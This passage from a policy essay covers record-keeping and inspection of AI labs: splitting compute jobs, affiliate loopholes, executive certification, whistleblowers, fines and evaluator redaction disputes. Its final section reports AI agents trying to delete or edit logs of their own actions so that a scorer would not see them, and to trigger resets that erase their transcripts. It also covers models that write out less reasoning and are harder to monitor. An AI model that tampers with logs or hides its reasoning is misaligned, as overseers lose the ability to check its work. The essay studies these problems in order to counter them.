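A rule could also require the lab to list each document it withholds, with the date, author and subject, as parties to American lawsuits do. A neutral lawyer could then read a random sample of those documents and check whether the lab had genuine grounds for withholding them.

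### Splitting work and moving it elsewhere

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Splitting a withdrawal to avoid the report is a crime, even if the money was legally obtained. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House, withdrew $952,000 in amounts below $10,000. He pleaded guilty in 2015 and received a 15-month sentence the next year. The rule works because banks can see the whole account and add up the small withdrawals.

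Suppose a treaty required a person to approve any job above 1,000 chip-hours. The overnight experiment, at 3,072 chip-hours, would need approval, but if the agent split it into four jobs of 768, none of them would. A rule that adds up all jobs from one agent session, or with one contribution number, would bring the total back to 3,072.

A lab could use the same trick with training. The FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives would counter this by counting later fine-tuning and other substantial changes to a model toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer that trained a model with 9×10²⁵ operations and added 2×10²⁵ afterwards would cross it.

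The bill also counts affiliates' revenue and AI spending toward a company's thresholds, so a lab couldn't escape them by splitting into small firms. But it defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or that another controls, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this could leave out a subsidiary that the lab owns directly. Adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would close the gap. New York's amended law also counts affiliates, with a threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. That rule is untested because the law takes effect in January 2027.

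An independent contractor is not an affiliate under either text. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. A record-keeping law could follow this model and make a lab responsible for the records of any company that does research for it.

### Signatures, insiders and fines

Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of US-listed companies have had to certify their financial reports, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. An early prosecution showed the limits of this rule. Five former finance chiefs of the hospital company HealthSouth pleaded guilty in connection with an accounting fraud, but in 2005 a jury acquitted the former chief executive, Richard Scrushy, who said he hadn't known about it.

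An executive's signature is more useful if they must check something before signing. Each quarter, a named executive at a lab could certify that the job ledger covers every registered chip, and attach the results of the nightly deletion tests. The FRONTIER Act would require the outside assessor's lead partner to sign a certification that the report omits nothing material, but it would not require the developer's executives to certify the records on which the report relies.

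Insiders can tell inspectors about a complete log that the lab has hidden from them. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million, and had paid out more than $2 billion by 2024. It also keeps their names confidential. California's SB 53 protects employees of AI developers who report dangers. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's law has no such protection.

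After the firings at OpenAI, Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. OpenAI says it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information, not for speaking out. Either way, staff need to know what they may tell an inspector before they speak to one. A treaty could give every employee the right to talk to inspectors without permission. The lab could only ask the inspectors to keep its secrets.

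Fines deter only if they exceed what a lab could gain. In the earlier example, a lab could hide 0.6 million chip-hours a month among its unexplained hours. At $2 each, those hours would be worth $14.4 million a year, not counting the advantage over competitors. New York's law originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. At those levels, the lab would profit even if inspectors caught it every year. If they caught one breach in ten, the fine would have to exceed $144 million to deter it.

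The FRONTIER Act's fines of up to $1 million a day could pass that level in five months. A treaty could also penalize a lab in chip-hours, for example by deducting three from its next allowance for each one it failed to explain.

### What may outside evaluators see and publish?

The most public argument of 2026 about labs' records was over redaction. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators working inside labs should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent.

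The labs' main concern is that evaluators could take their trade secrets to rivals. Technology companies routinely bar outside firms from sharing what they learn, and Anthropic says model architectures carry a high risk of leaking. OpenAI points out that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet.

Evaluators reply that they can protect confidential information and still report their conclusions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and testers who try to break into their systems. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation. METR also asked for private interviews with staff and disclosure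 of access limits and redactions.

The two companies then reached different arrangements. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's agreement of 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with four groups a month later. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces the terms for one of them, Apollo Research.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
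|---|---|---|
| Presence | Six people with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| Main limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack, and OpenAI must approve staff before substantive talks |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined ones, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
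| What staff say | Employees should share information outside the excluded categories | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. Critics said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's terms fell short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. The lack of Slack access matters especially for automated research, because Anthropic used Slack messages to estimate how much of its own research is led by AI.

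Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI has refused to confirm a statement, and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This works as a mild adverse inference, because readers learn that OpenAI withheld something.

Voluntary access also affects which redactions evaluators contest. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions because it needed good relations with companies. METR also let participants leave the exercise silently. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30 verbatim. METR stands by its conclusions in both cases, but the redactions limit what outsiders can check.

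Evaluators can test a model without seeing all of a lab's secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the audit group AVERI tested Google's Gemini without seeing the model's weights, using questions that Google couldn't see. AVERI alone graded the answers. It published no safety score, and the method still depended partly on trusting Google. This approach suits tests with fixed questions better than research records, because an inspector has to read the records to learn what an experiment was for.

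An inspectorate with legal powers could avoid much of the dispute over publication. Evaluators insist on the right to publish because they have no other way to put pressure on a lab, but inspectors could report a breach to governments in confidence. A treaty could therefore give labs considerable say over public reports but none over what inspectors read. The FRONTIER Act would let officials challenge an overbroad redaction in the public version of an assessor's report. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to rule on the challenge and could read the original in private, but could judge only the passages that the assessor had been able to see and write about.

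### When agents do the work

Human researchers settle much in conversation, while today's AI agents usually write out their instructions, commands and much of their reasoning. Automation should therefore make records fuller and easier to test for completeness. To check whether OpenAI had given it all the relevant transcripts, METR drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the action that had written each one. It estimated that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, and a record of a bit over 90% of the activity itself. The test worked because the board was a second record that OpenAI had not compiled for the investigation.

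Agents can also thin the record themselves. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents tried to delete or edit logs of their own actions because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found no case where they succeeded, but couldn't rule one out. Others tried to trigger a reset of their working environment, which would have erased recent activity from their transcripts. Inspectors should therefore expect each reset to have its own log entry, written outside the environment.

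Evidence can be as hard to find in an enormous record as in a thin one. METR's team relied on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The analysis used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, or about $300 per transcript, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The team found errors in the agents' work and expects that others remain. A lab could fully comply with a request by handing over everything and leaving inspectors to find the relevant hour. Linked core fields could counter this by pointing inspectors to that hour.

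The lab still decides which models do its research, and some may write down less of their reasoning. According to The Wall Street Journal, workers at AI companies discussed efforts during the summer to build models that reason for longer with fewer written steps. Balesni, whom OpenAI later fired, and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, each drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. In September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI's research leaders say that preventing such a race would take a commitment from the whole industry.

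A lab might adopt such a model only because it is faster, but the record would be just as thin. A retention rule can't preserve reasoning that a model never writes. The session record could include a field showing whether the model's reasoning was stored in full, as a summary or not at all. A treaty could also reserve large research jobs for models that reason in readable text. Written reasoning may not reflect everything that influences a model, but without it inspectors would have to infer an experiment's purpose from commands and code, much as Hugging Face had to infer the agents' motive in July.
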